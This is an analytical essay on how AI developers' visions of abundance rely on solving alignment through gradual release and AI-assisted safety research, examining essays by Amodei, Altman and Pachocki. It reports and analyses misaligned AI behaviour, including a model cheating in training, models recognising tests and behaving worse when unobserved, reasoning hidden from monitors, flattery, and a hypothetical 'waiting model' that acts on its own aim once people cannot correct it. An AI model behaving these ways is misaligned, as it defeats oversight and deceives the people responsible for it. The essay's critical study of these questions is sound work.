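# Solving alignment along the way: gradual release and AI-assisted safety research as assumptions in visions of AI abundance

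## What abundance visions promise and what they assume about alignment

An abundance vision is a public text in which an AI developer or technologist promises very large gains in health, wealth or knowledge from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The best-known recent ones come from the heads of AI companies. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, explained why it was building advanced AI despite the risks. Its first reason was that the technology would lead to a much better world than people can imagine today.

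In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He reasons that more than half of biology's progress comes from roughly one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. Because a tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, he expects that far more talent would raise the rate tenfold or more. He is sceptical that a century of progress could fit into a single year, because experiments on cells and animals cannot be rushed. The results he considers likely include the end of most cancer, the prevention of Alzheimer's disease and a human lifespan of about 150 years.

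Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. In his account, AI speeds up AI research, robots build more robots and data centres, and the price of intelligence falls towards the price of the electricity used to produce it.

### Powerful AI, superintelligence and alignment

Amodei dislikes the term "artificial general intelligence" and writes of "powerful AI" instead. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can do anything a remote worker can, such as use a computer, order materials, direct staff and operate laboratory equipment. It works alone on tasks that last days or weeks. Its owner can run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Superintelligence is a stronger term, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans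 at nearly all intellectual tasks.

One expected route from today's systems to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that the fully autonomous version is not happening today. A partial version is well under way. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August of that year its research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) for every workday of human labour, though people still set the priorities and judged the results. Much of the rapid progress in visions of abundance comes from this loop. Altman, for example, imagines a decade's worth of research in a year, or in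 a month.

Alignment means getting an AI system to act reliably on human intentions and values, including when nobody is checking. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, distinguishes goal alignment from value alignment. Goal alignment is whether the system tries to accomplish the goal people set it. Value alignment is whether it holds to general principles, such as honesty, when its instructions are unclear or conflicting, or when somebody is trying to lead it astray. A system could do well on goal alignment and badly on value alignment. Lehane points out that a model can be misaligned without malice or consciousness if it pursues an objective in ways that violate what people intended or the boundaries they set.

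Pachocki attributes the difficulty of alignment to generalisation, which means applying what a system learned in training to new situations. Developers can reward good behaviour only in the situations they think to include in training, and as systems become more capable, people use them in settings that are less and less like those situations. No satisfactory theory predicts how systems will behave in these settings, and Pachocki doubts that researchers can develop one soon, at least without help from more powerful AI.

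Some misalignment leaves most of a technology's benefit intact, just as chemists can still benefit from a program that proposes drug candidates and is wrong a tenth of the time. Altman's example is the social media feed, which keeps people scrolling against their own longer-term wishes. It is a nuisance, perhaps a serious one, but society survives it. A misaligned powerful AI may deliver none of the promised abundance and do great harm, because the abilities that would produce the benefit would serve equally well whatever the system pursued instead. Amodei's forecast for biology depends on AI that acts as a "virtual biologist", designing experiments, controlling lab robots and telling human staff what to run. If such a system had an aim that its developers did not intend, its speed, access and millions of copies would all serve that aim, and the people checking its work would know less biology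 than it does. Pachocki expects some agents to pursue objectives of their own, and to bargain with, trick or blackmail people along the way. A cancer drug from the system's second year of work would not make up for people being unable to correct it or switch it off by the third.

### The argument and its missing premise

The visions, read together with what the same companies publish about safety, suggest an argument of four steps:

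1. Advanced AI can bring the promised benefits.
2. It will bring them only if it is aligned.
3. Nobody can yet align systems much more capable than people.
4. So the development of more capable AI should go on.

This argument is a reconstruction, and its parts come from different company documents. Amodei's and Altman's essays supply the first step. Pachocki implies the second when he writes that "future aligned AI" could bring broad material abundance. He states the third directly, writing that he believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI likewise writes that it does not yet know how to get safely all the way to recursive self-improvement with aligned systems. The conclusion appears in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, in which Altman and OpenAI's president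 Greg Brockman called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" while proposing limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people.

The fourth step does not follow from the first three, and some people accept those three but conclude the opposite. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Amodei, who largely agrees with him that the danger exists, has proposed slowing down. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström repeats his own answer, which is to stop the car.

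A further premise separates them, that developers will solve alignment in time, during development. Amodei comes close to stating it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). One of his reasons for rejecting a pause is that he believes "it is possible to build AI safely", and he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The argument needs more than the possibility of a solution, however. Developers' current methods must be able to find one, and must do so before anyone builds a system whose failure can't be reversed. Developers must also not mistake a failed solution for a working one, which is a real concern when the system being tested is more capable than the testers. Every developer able to build such a system must then apply the solution, including those who are behind and in a hurry. The claim that alignment will be "solved in time" includes all of these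 conditions, and each needs its own evidence.

The premise doesn't have to be certain, either. Let *p* be the probability that developers solve alignment in time, *B* the value of the benefits if they do, and *L* the loss if they don't, and count stopping as zero. Going on then has a better expected result than stopping when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, that is, when *p* is greater than *L*/(*B* + *L*). If the loss is as large as the benefit, *p* must exceed 50%. If it is nine times as large, *p* must exceed 90%. This calculation is crude, because stopping would harm people whose illnesses AI might have cured, and developers who go on now can still stop later if the evidence turns bad, which lowers the probability they need at the outset. But it shows that believing safety is possible, without estimating how probable it is, doesn't settle whether to go on.

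Developers have other reasons for continuing. Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI. This could justify continuing even if the odds of solving alignment were poor, provided the alternative was worse, but only as the lesser evil, and it would not support promises of cured diseases. Pachocki thinks the strongest case for training much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other people's AI. That argument still assumes alignment will be solved, since by Pachocki's own account the defenders will need AI that is "powerful, aligned".

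The visions therefore depend on their premise about alignment, which usually rests on two strategies. The first is iterative deployment, which means releasing AI systems in steps of growing capability and using what each release shows to make the next one safer. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) counts it among the most important things OpenAI has worked out, though he says it is not the company's only safety strategy. The second is AI-assisted alignment research, in which AI systems do part or most of the work. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) say they believe sufficient progress on alignment will require AIs working alongside researchers.

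Both ideas make development itself the source of the solution. If people learn to align AI by releasing it, and if only more capable AI can finish the research, then stopping development would also stop progress on alignment, and the third step of the argument becomes a reason to continue rather than a reason to stop. Pachocki notes that OpenAI's concrete advances in alignment have mostly been closely tied to advances in capability. Monitoring a model's written reasoning, for instance, became possible only once there were models that reasoned in writing. But this connection counts against continuing if capability grows faster than the understanding it yields. Fortune (2026) reports both the hope that recursive self-improvement will produce a breakthrough in alignment and the fear among many safety experts that alignment will not keep up with everything else self-improvement accelerates.

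### Assumptions, conditions, forecasts and plans

A bridging assumption is a claim, unstated or stated without argument, that connects today's unsolved alignment problem to the promised benefits. Two examples are "We will learn to make it safe as we release it" and "AI will do the safety research". Texts about the future of AI contain several other kinds of statement that look similar, and a critic who treats them all as bridging assumptions will be unfair to the writers.

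An explicit condition is something that must be true before something else happens or should happen. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) sets one by stating that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to robustly align and control them. Altman gives another as a sequence in which alignment is solved first and superintelligence is then made cheap and widely available. Setting a condition doesn't mean predicting that anyone will meet it, so Altman's statement would not be false if alignment research failed and the sequence stopped at its first step.

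A forecast commits the writer to a claim that can be checked later. In November 2025, OpenAI expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. These forecasts are about capability, but a writer could also forecast that alignment will be solved by some year, with a probability and reasons. That would no longer be a bridging assumption, because readers could examine the reasons.

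OpenAI plans to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and to use it on alignment, among other things. The company could carry out this plan in full and still not get the result it wants. Altman and Pachocki claim that AI help is necessary for sufficient progress. Even if they are right, the plan will work only if that help, together with whatever else the company does, is enough.

In practice the kinds overlap, most often when a text states a condition once and then proceeds as if it had been met. Amodei, for example, says at the outset that his vision is conditional on everything going right. But his 5 to 10 years start when powerful AI arrives, which he thought could be as early as 2026. For the timetable to hold, the systems must be aligned on arrival or very soon after. If alignment took another decade, the compressed century of biology would presumably have to wait for it. He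 discusses the dangers at length in a separate essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). That division is reasonable, but someone who reads only the first essay will find a timetable for the cures and none for the alignment they depend on.

An argument can rest on an unproved assumption and still be right. Every plan for the future relies on some unproved claims, including the proposal to stop AI development, which assumes that governments could enforce a halt on every company and country able to continue, and that the halt would do less harm than the danger it averted. Some assumptions are also well founded even though the people who rely on them never say why. An engineer who designs a bridge does not argue that steel is strong, because others have measured its strength. The two claims about alignment have no such measurements behind them for systems more capable than their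 makers, since nobody has yet aligned one. The available evidence comes from weaker systems, and it bears on the claims only as far as stronger systems resemble them. Amodei's promise to stop if he came to believe that safe AI was impossible also depends on that evidence, and on somebody deciding beforehand which results would change his mind.

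## Where developers' essays and plans rely on the two assumptions

Some developers' texts rely heavily on learning through gradual release or on AI-assisted alignment research, while others mention neither, even when the same person wrote them. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, included both ideas. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems generally smarter than humans. Since then, OpenAI's leaders and Amodei have sometimes argued for the two ideas, sometimes assumed them without argument, and sometimes left them out.

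A writer may leave out a bridging assumption, state it without argument, argue for it, or state it and then doubt it. A writer who leaves it out has to lead the reader from the danger to the benefits some other way. The table sorts the seven main texts into these four kinds, separately for each assumption, because a writer may defend one and never mention the other.

| Text | Learning through gradual release | AI-assisted alignment research |
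|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023) | Argued for | Stated without argument |
| Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) | Absent | Absent |
| Altman, *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) | Absent | Absent |
| OpenAI, *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) | Stated without argument | Absent |
| Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) | Argued for in part | Absent |
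| Altman and Pachocki, *Built for broad benefit* (June 2026) | Stated without argument | Argued for as necessary, but not as sufficient |
| Pachocki, *An Alien Mind* (September 2026) | Absent | Stated and doubted |

### OpenAI's plan of 2023

In its 2023 plan, OpenAI believed the upside of AGI was so great that stopping development forever was neither possible nor desirable, and concluded that society and developers "have to figure out how to get it right". That conclusion doesn't give any reason to think they can. OpenAI gives its reason later in the plan, in the argument for gradual release.

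OpenAI said that what seems right in theory often turns out strangely in practice, and that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so planning everything beforehand would be very difficult. It favored releasing weaker systems first and learning from them while the stakes were fairly low, to avoid situations in which people have only one chance to get something right.

OpenAI hoped to learn mostly about social questions from gradual release, such as what AI systems should be allowed to do, how to combat bias and how to deal with lost jobs. It also wanted governments to have time to regulate. People can settle these social questions by living with a technology for a while, but OpenAI did not explain why living with a weak system would teach anyone to align a much stronger one. Its example of progress on alignment was the move from the first GPT-3 to InstructGPT and ChatGPT, all of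 which were far less capable than the people who built them.

OpenAI covered AI-assisted alignment research in a single sentence. In the shorter term, AI would help people evaluate the outputs of complex models and monitor complex systems, and in the longer term it would help them come up with new alignment techniques. OpenAI gave no reason to expect that these techniques would be good enough or come in time.

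OpenAI did set itself a condition, though. It wrote that safety and capability often have to advance together, but that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress must increase. It named no unit for either, so nobody outside the company could check whether the ratio was increasing. In September 2026, three and a half years later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, was still unsure whether the company would meet this condition. He warned that progress in alignment that carries over to new situations "may not sufficiently outstrip" progress in general intelligence.

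### The visions of 2024 and 2025

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a world in which everything goes right. He explains at the start that he usually writes about risks because market forces will bring many of the benefits anyway, whereas human choices can greatly change the risks, and because AI companies that praise their own technology can sound like propagandists. Alignment comes up in a list of things that limit what intelligence can achieve. He writes that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people to get its results, and that if the AI is unaligned, "we're back to talking about risks". The essay needs neither assumption about how alignment will be solved, because it covers only the case in which AI is aligned.

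Amodei's condition that "everything goes right" requires a series of successes. In a footnote, he says that powerful AI will probably help to build still more powerful AI, although he expects slow experiments and other limits to reduce the effect on science. His 5 to 10 years of compressed progress would then span several generations of systems, and each would have to be aligned when it took over the laboratory work.

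In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman makes alignment the first of two steps, ahead of wide access to superintelligence. He sets a very high standard for it, requiring that people can "robustly guarantee" that AI systems act towards what humanity collectively wants over the long term. He gives no method or date for this step, though he expects systems that reach novel insights in 2026 and says robots that do tasks in the physical world may follow in 2027.

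Altman's confidence comes from the record of capability research. He thinks that the least likely part of the work is over, because the insights behind systems such as GPT-4 will take developers very far, and that most of the path ahead "is now lit". Those insights made systems more capable, but he does not argue that they also advanced alignment. His essay therefore assumes, without argument, that developers will solve alignment in time, and it does not invoke either of the usual supports for that premise, gradual release and AI-assisted safety research.

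Altman places learning from mistakes in the second step, after alignment. He says society is resilient and will adapt quickly once many people have superintelligence. He deserves credit for that order, since he isn't proposing to learn how to align superintelligence by releasing it widely. But the order is hard to reconcile with his opening claim that the takeoff has already started. If AI is already speeding up the research that leads to superintelligence, people must solve alignment while that process runs. Altman could reply that his order applies only to wide access, but then he has left out the period when a company uses a superintelligent system internally before releasing it.

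OpenAI's recommendations of November 2025 are more guarded. OpenAI calls the risks of superintelligence potentially catastrophic and says that aligning and controlling it "requires more technical work". It also says that alignment research might lead the whole field to decide to slow down. It makes five recommendations. The closest to the technical work is that leading developers should share safety research and agree on standards. The others concern public oversight, society's resilience, measurement of AI's effects and people's access to it. None includes a reason to expect the technical work to succeed.

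OpenAI's recommendation on resilience relies on learning through use. It compares AI with the internet, where people built a field of cybersecurity, with encryption, monitoring and emergency response teams. This did not remove the risk, but it lowered it enough for society to rely on the internet. The comparison works if failures stay small enough for people to survive them and learn. Most computer intrusions have been that small, but a failure of superintelligence might not be. OpenAI says resilience is essential both in a future where AI spreads like earlier technologies and in one where superintelligence arrives at unprecedented speed. It does not explain why an approach taken from the slower future would be adequate in the faster one.

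### Amodei's four defences

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues for the missing step, first by disputing how likely misalignment is. He rejects a common pessimistic argument that training a model on many different tasks teaches it that power helps with nearly all of them, so a capable enough model will inevitably seek power. He replies that this assumes a model with one narrow goal, whereas real models take on a wide range of humanlike motives from the text they learn from. He also thinks that people who do not build AI every day underestimate how often such clean predictions fail. He still considers misalignment a real danger, because models develop strange behaviour for many reasons and some of it may be persistent and destructive.

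He then proposes four defences:

1. Train the model's character, using a written constitution that sets out principles and explains them.
2. Develop interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, to find out why it behaves as it does.
3. Monitor models in use and publish the problems, so that other companies can look for them too.
4. Pass laws, beginning with rules that make developers disclose their safety practices.

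Gradual release matters most for the third defence, because people can monitor a model in use only once somebody is using it.

Amodei's best evidence that developers can learn along the way comes from an experiment at Anthropic. Researchers told Claude, the company's model, not to cheat, then trained it in real training environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, and afterwards it behaved destructively in other ways too, as if it had concluded that it was a bad person. Before release, the researchers worked out the cause and changed the instruction, telling Claude to cheat whenever it could because that would help them understand their environments. The wider bad behaviour stopped. But Amodei thinks there are probably a vast number of such traps, that some may become evident only when it is too late, and that they are especially likely when AI goes from being less powerful than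 people to more powerful.

He therefore wants safety from several independent sources, and much of his case depends on their being independent. Suppose three checks each miss one dangerous fault in ten. If their misses are unrelated, one fault in a thousand gets past all three, but if all three miss the same faults, one in ten still does. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise some of Anthropic's alignment tests as tests, so good results on them may mean little. But when interpretability researchers altered a model internally to make it believe that it was not being evaluated, it became more misaligned. Interpretability had revealed a problem that ordinary testing could miss, which suggests that the two checks are at least partly independent. However, he also warns that developers across the industry share training and alignment techniques, and that these may fail together.

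Amodei concludes that "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully. He gives a forecast with reasons, which the earlier visions lacked, but it is too vague to settle whether to proceed. Good odds could mean a 60% or a 95% chance of success, and if the loss from failure would be nine times the benefit of success, only 95% would be high enough.

AI-assisted alignment research is not among the four defences. This is surprising because Amodei says in the same essay that AI may be only one or two years from building its own successors without human help. If AI speeds up capability research and nothing comparable speeds up the defences, the defences will fall behind. By September 2026 he had reached much the same conclusion, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that self-improving AI could outrun people's ability to understand and control it, and calling for slower capability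 progress so that safety work could keep up.

He also said he had not wanted to slow down in 2023 because the models of that time could hardly deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment, he argued, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models a "gold mine" and believes that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good argument for building capable models before trying to finish alignment research, but a weaker one for releasing them, since researchers can study unreleased models.

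### OpenAI's plan of 2026 and Pachocki's doubts

Altman and Pachocki open their plan of June 2026 with electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s, where it first made daily work easier and later helped transform medicine and industry. In a note they add the example of the car, which became broadly beneficial only because societies introduced seatbelts, traffic laws, driving licences and crash tests. Cars are a fair example of learning through use because accidents were frequent, separate and visible, and each one left most of the world unharmed. But a car brakes much the same on the test track as on the road, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 has already shown that developers cannot count on AI to behave the same in testing as in use.

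Learning from release plays only a small part in the plan. Altman and Pachocki place it in OpenAI's second phase, when the company released its systems and learned from how people used them. In the third phase, now beginning, the company aims to make advanced AI abundant and affordable as well as safe.

They give reasons for relying on AI assistance with alignment. They expect AI research done by AI to set the pace of progress within a few years. Alignment is a hard research problem, so human researchers will need AI systems that can test ideas, find mistakes and "iterate alongside us". This explains why the help may be necessary, but they do not argue that AI will advance alignment at least as well as it advances capability. Pachocki later gave a reason for doubt when he observed that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones. Progress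 on alignment is among the harder things to measure.

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki calls the planned automated researcher, and its work on alignment, OpenAI's most urgent aim. He adds that the company could make its models better at mathematical research but does not prioritize this, because self-improvement and automated alignment research are more urgent. OpenAI therefore already allocates its effort on the assumption that AI will help with safety research. The automated researcher is unfinished. According to OpenAI figures reported by Fortune, people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. Researchers also handed over very little of the high-level planning.

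Pachocki then gives reasons why the plan might fail. Until somebody develops the missing theory of generalisation, OpenAI has to check its models by observation. Its main method has been to read their chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. This is becoming less useful because models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers have to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any of it down. Pachocki thinks that researchers may need more powerful AI to help develop the theory. If so, OpenAI would have to trust that AI before the theory existed, based on a form of monitoring that is getting weaker. He hopes that researchers can improve monitoring, partly by giving monitors direct access to what happens inside the model, but he does not claim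 to have solved the problem.

Pachocki is also less confident than Amodei about current training methods. He says that rewarding a model for following a written specification or constitution works well in the average case but can break down in situations that training did not cover. Another approach tries to bring out an aligned character that the model can already imitate from the text it has read. He objects that a model trained heavily to reach very hard goals can learn to twist its well-meaning thoughts to justify whatever reaches the goal. Amodei's first defence uses both approaches, and he reported in January that training at the level of character "generalizes well". The two companies use similar methods, but even Amodei says there is no way to know for sure how far to trust them.

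In June 2025 Altman thought that once alignment was solved, the main task would be to distribute superintelligence widely. By the end of November 2026 he no longer regarded alignment as enough. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes his and Brockman's warning that even if developers build perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". AI-assisted research could not remove this doubt even if it succeeded in solving alignment.

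### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI

Leaders at the other large developers have taken less definite positions. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that senior staff from Google DeepMind and other companies signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. The signatories say AI could make the future dramatically better but that this "is not guaranteed". They would have less reason to ask for a way to slow down if they were sure alignment would be solved in time.

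Mustafa Suleyman leads a Microsoft team pursuing what he calls "humanist superintelligence", meaning advanced capabilities built to serve people. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risks*, he said that the company would pair capability development with safety guardrails. He states the assumption without arguing for it. "Humanist" describes a superintelligence that has been successfully aligned, and a promise of guardrails does not show how to align one.

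Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, responded favourably to Amodei's call for a slower pace. His approval suggests that he does not assume alignment will be solved in time either, though it does not commit him to any view of how developers will solve it.

### Whether an essay about benefits may leave out the risks

Amodei could answer critics of the missing step in *Machines of Loving Grace* by saying that an essay about the benefits of success is not a safety plan. Such essays are also useful. Amodei argues that fear is not enough to motivate people, and that they need a picture of something worth fighting for.

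The defence works where the author argues for the missing step elsewhere, about systems of the same strength, as Amodei does. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he repeats his earlier definition of powerful AI, so his four defences have to work for the same "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that was to cure the diseases in the first essay. The two essays fit together, though he published the second 15 months after the first.

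Altman can only partly rely on the defence. OpenAI had argued for gradual release in 2023, and again in a statement on safety in March 2025, three months before *The Gentle Singularity*. But Altman asks for a robust guarantee, and learning from release cannot provide one, because it shows only how systems have behaved so far, among the people who happened to use them.

An essay about benefits can't defensibly set alignment aside if it also recommends a course of action. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei advises a coalition of democracies to gain a lead over authoritarian states, partly by "scaling quickly". Whether that is good advice depends on whether alignment can keep up, a question he had set aside. He answered it in January 2026 by proposing to deny authoritarian states advanced chips, which would give democracies a few years' lead to use for building AI more carefully. In the same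 essay he reported that US policymakers had largely rejected such measures. By September, having worked through the argument about alignment that his 2024 advice required, he was asking for a slower pace.

Readers may also take such an essay as more than a thought experiment. Karpf points out that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and speaks of a market worth $30 trillion. An investor who has read about the cures may well assume that the condition "if everything goes right" will be met.

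### How far the assumptions are hidden

An assumption is hidden if an author needs it but does not acknowledge it. This description partly fits *The Gentle Singularity*, where Altman names solving alignment as a task and then writes as though its completion were assured. It fits the texts of 2026 poorly. Altman and Pachocki say outright that they are counting on AI to help with alignment, and Pachocki explains why this may not work. Amodei lists his defences and their weaknesses, and he has let alignment affect Anthropic's schedule. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the quality of its alignment.

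The texts of 2026 are still vague about dates. OpenAI has a target date for its automated researcher, but not for when it expects the researcher's work to have produced adequate alignment. In his September essay, Amodei first says he believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, then asks for more time to make AI safe. That range is wide enough to allow for a delay of a year or two, but he does not say whether it already includes one.

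They also say little about why the effort should succeed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. This would be unfair to Amodei's writing as a whole, given the long argument he published in January, but it does identify a gap in the opening of his November essay. There, Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He says the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can see inside them and whether they hold them back when something looks wrong. Care surely changes the odds, but a risk can fall a long way and still be too high, and his claim does not establish how low the best choices could bring it.

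## Learning from gradual release: the argument and its conditions

A company that releases a new model every month is practising iterative deployment only if it watches how people use each model, works out why things go wrong, and would change or hold back the next model because of what it found.

Testing before release takes place in conditions the developer chose, so it mostly covers questions the developer thought to ask. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) gives the usual reason for also learning from real-world use, which is that nobody can predict in a laboratory all the ways people will use or abuse a system.

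*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access to AI systems, from fully closed to fully open. In a staged release, the developer opens up a single system over a period set in advance, pausing between stages to study possible harms and watch for malicious use. The process ends when the public has the whole system, whereas iterative deployment continues from one generation of systems to the next.

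### GPT-2 and the dispute over its history

Gradual release grew out of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would not release the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), because people might use it to generate deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. It released a version about 8% of that size and called the decision an experiment. In May it adopted what it called staged release, published a model about a quarter of the full size, and shared larger ones with outside researchers.

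That August, OpenAI published a version half the full size and reported what it had learned in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. In research at Cornell University, 72% of one group of readers found articles by GPT-2 credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the New York Times. Software for detecting machine-written text reached an accuracy in the low to mid 90s, but OpenAI thought a practical detector would probably need at least 99.9%. The company still planned to release the full model, but said its partners' findings or malicious use of the August version could change the plan. It released the full model nine months after the first announcement.

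In March 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gave a different account of this episode, attributing the caution over GPT-2 to an old belief that AGI would arrive in one discontinuous moment. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, objected publicly, as Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. He said that none of the caution depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly. OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one, so in his view it was already following the philosophy it now calls iterative deployment. He feared that the new account made concern look alarmist and would let the company keep releasing models unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

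OpenAI's posts from 2019 mostly support Brundage. In them, the company discussed how people might misuse the model, how soon others could copy it, and what norms researchers should follow when publishing, but did not mention a sudden arrival of AGI. However, the stages were not part of the original announcement, and MIT Technology Review described them at the time as a revision of OpenAI's stance. Jack Clark, who helped write that announcement, has since become more critical of acting on speculation. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Clark's view that it is a big problem when people justify present policy with imagined future risks.

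GPT-2 is a reason to release models sooner if OpenAI's caution was needless, but if it was an early trial of gradual release, the absence of disaster is just the trial's result. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thinks the worries look silly only in hindsight, and that the point of releasing gradually was to test them while OpenAI could still turn the model off. But OpenAI had less control than that. Anyone could download each version, so the company couldn't recall a version after releasing it and could only withhold the next one.

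### The argument from continuous progress

In its 2025 statement, OpenAI contrasts two ways AI might develop. If progress is discontinuous, AI systems solve toy problems until one of them suddenly changes the world. Developers can prepare for that moment only by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous. If progress is continuous, the first AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI concludes that in this case "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

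The conclusion also requires that each system resemble the one before it in whatever makes it safe or dangerous. OpenAI partly acknowledges this. It says that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones, and that a future model's risks may be unacceptable even given its benefits. In that case, OpenAI might test the model in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release tools the AI developed rather than the AI itself.

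The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants companies to stop racing to build superintelligence, questioned the word "continuous". Forecasters call progress continuous when it follows the trend of past data, and MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* points out that such a trend can be fast. In the statement MIRI was responding to, OpenAI expects the world after AGI to differ from today's more than today's differs from that of the 1500s, with the transformation starting within a few years. Continuous progress in this sense would make events easier to predict but would not give anyone more time to respond.

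Smooth growth in capability can also produce a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose a model has an aim its developers did not intend, and acts on it only when it estimates its chance of success at above 90%. Over four generations that chance rises steadily, from 20% to 45%, 70% and 95%. The developers see three well-behaved generations and then a fourth that acts against them, although its capability is on trend. Mowshowitz expects the most important changes to be of this kind. Safety methods may stop working just as failures become more dangerous, because greater capability causes both.

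### The loop step by step

Learning from release involves five steps. Two OpenAI reports give examples: *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), about GPT-3, and *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), about a model that works alone for long periods.

1. Release: the developer gives a limited group access. GPT-3 began as a private trial in 2020, and the 2026 model went only to OpenAI's own staff.
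2. Observe: the developer watches what happens. OpenAI had prepared for people using GPT-3 to spread political disinformation. It also caught people using it for spam about dubious medical products and for racist role-play.
3. Explain: the developer looks for the cause. OpenAI had limited the length of GPT-3's texts because it expected long misleading articles. A pilot study showed that the limit had little effect on rule-breaking, and the company came to think that short posts promoting misleading content might be the greater risk.
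4. Repair: the developer changes the model or its safeguards and checks the result. In 2026 OpenAI paused access after the model took unwanted actions that its tests had missed. It found that its models forgot instructions during long tasks, trained the new model to remember them, and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task. It then replayed some of the earlier situations before restoring limited access.
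5. Carry the lesson forward: the developer uses the failure to improve later systems. OpenAI turned the failures it had seen into new tests, and reports that improving the model's results on them also made it safer in use.

By 2026, OpenAI was applying the term to internal deployment as well as public release. Mowshowitz thinks developers can responsibly move faster when they keep deployment closed, because they have better options if something goes wrong. Of the two examples, only the 2026 case was a lesson in alignment, since OpenAI learned from GPT-3 mainly how people misuse a model.

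### Five conditions

Each step can break down, so the loop needs five conditions:

1. Failures show themselves to somebody who is looking.
2. Early failures are survivable.
3. The developer can reverse them.
4. Lessons from weaker systems carry over to more capable ones.
5. There is time to apply the lessons before the more capable systems arrive.

John Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, argues that if trial and error works for alignment, people will probably survive advanced AI, so most of the danger lies in the cases where it fails. Two faults show how different these cases can be: flattery, where a model praises users' bad ideas and agrees with their mistakes, and the fault of a hypothetical "waiting model", which behaves well while people can still correct it and pursues an aim of its own once they can't. Researchers disagree about how likely training is to produce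 a waiting model.

Flattery happens in ordinary conversations, and researchers can measure it by asking a model the same question with different opinions attached, although some of it goes unreported because people who enjoy flattery seldom complain. The waiting model gives no such sign, because in low-stakes use it would behave as well as an aligned one. Evidence shifts the odds between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other, so even a million good conversations would not help researchers tell the two models apart.

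Repairs can make failures harder to see. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the error messages on a dashboard, so they let the program fail silently. He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their output, has a similar effect because it favours mistakes that people overlook. In one real case, an AI system learned to hold a robot hand in front of a ball so that the hand appeared to be grasping it. A commenter objected that this training might still do enough good overall, because it fixes some problems even though it hides others. Wentworth replied that companies will fix the visible problems anyway, because customers complain about them.

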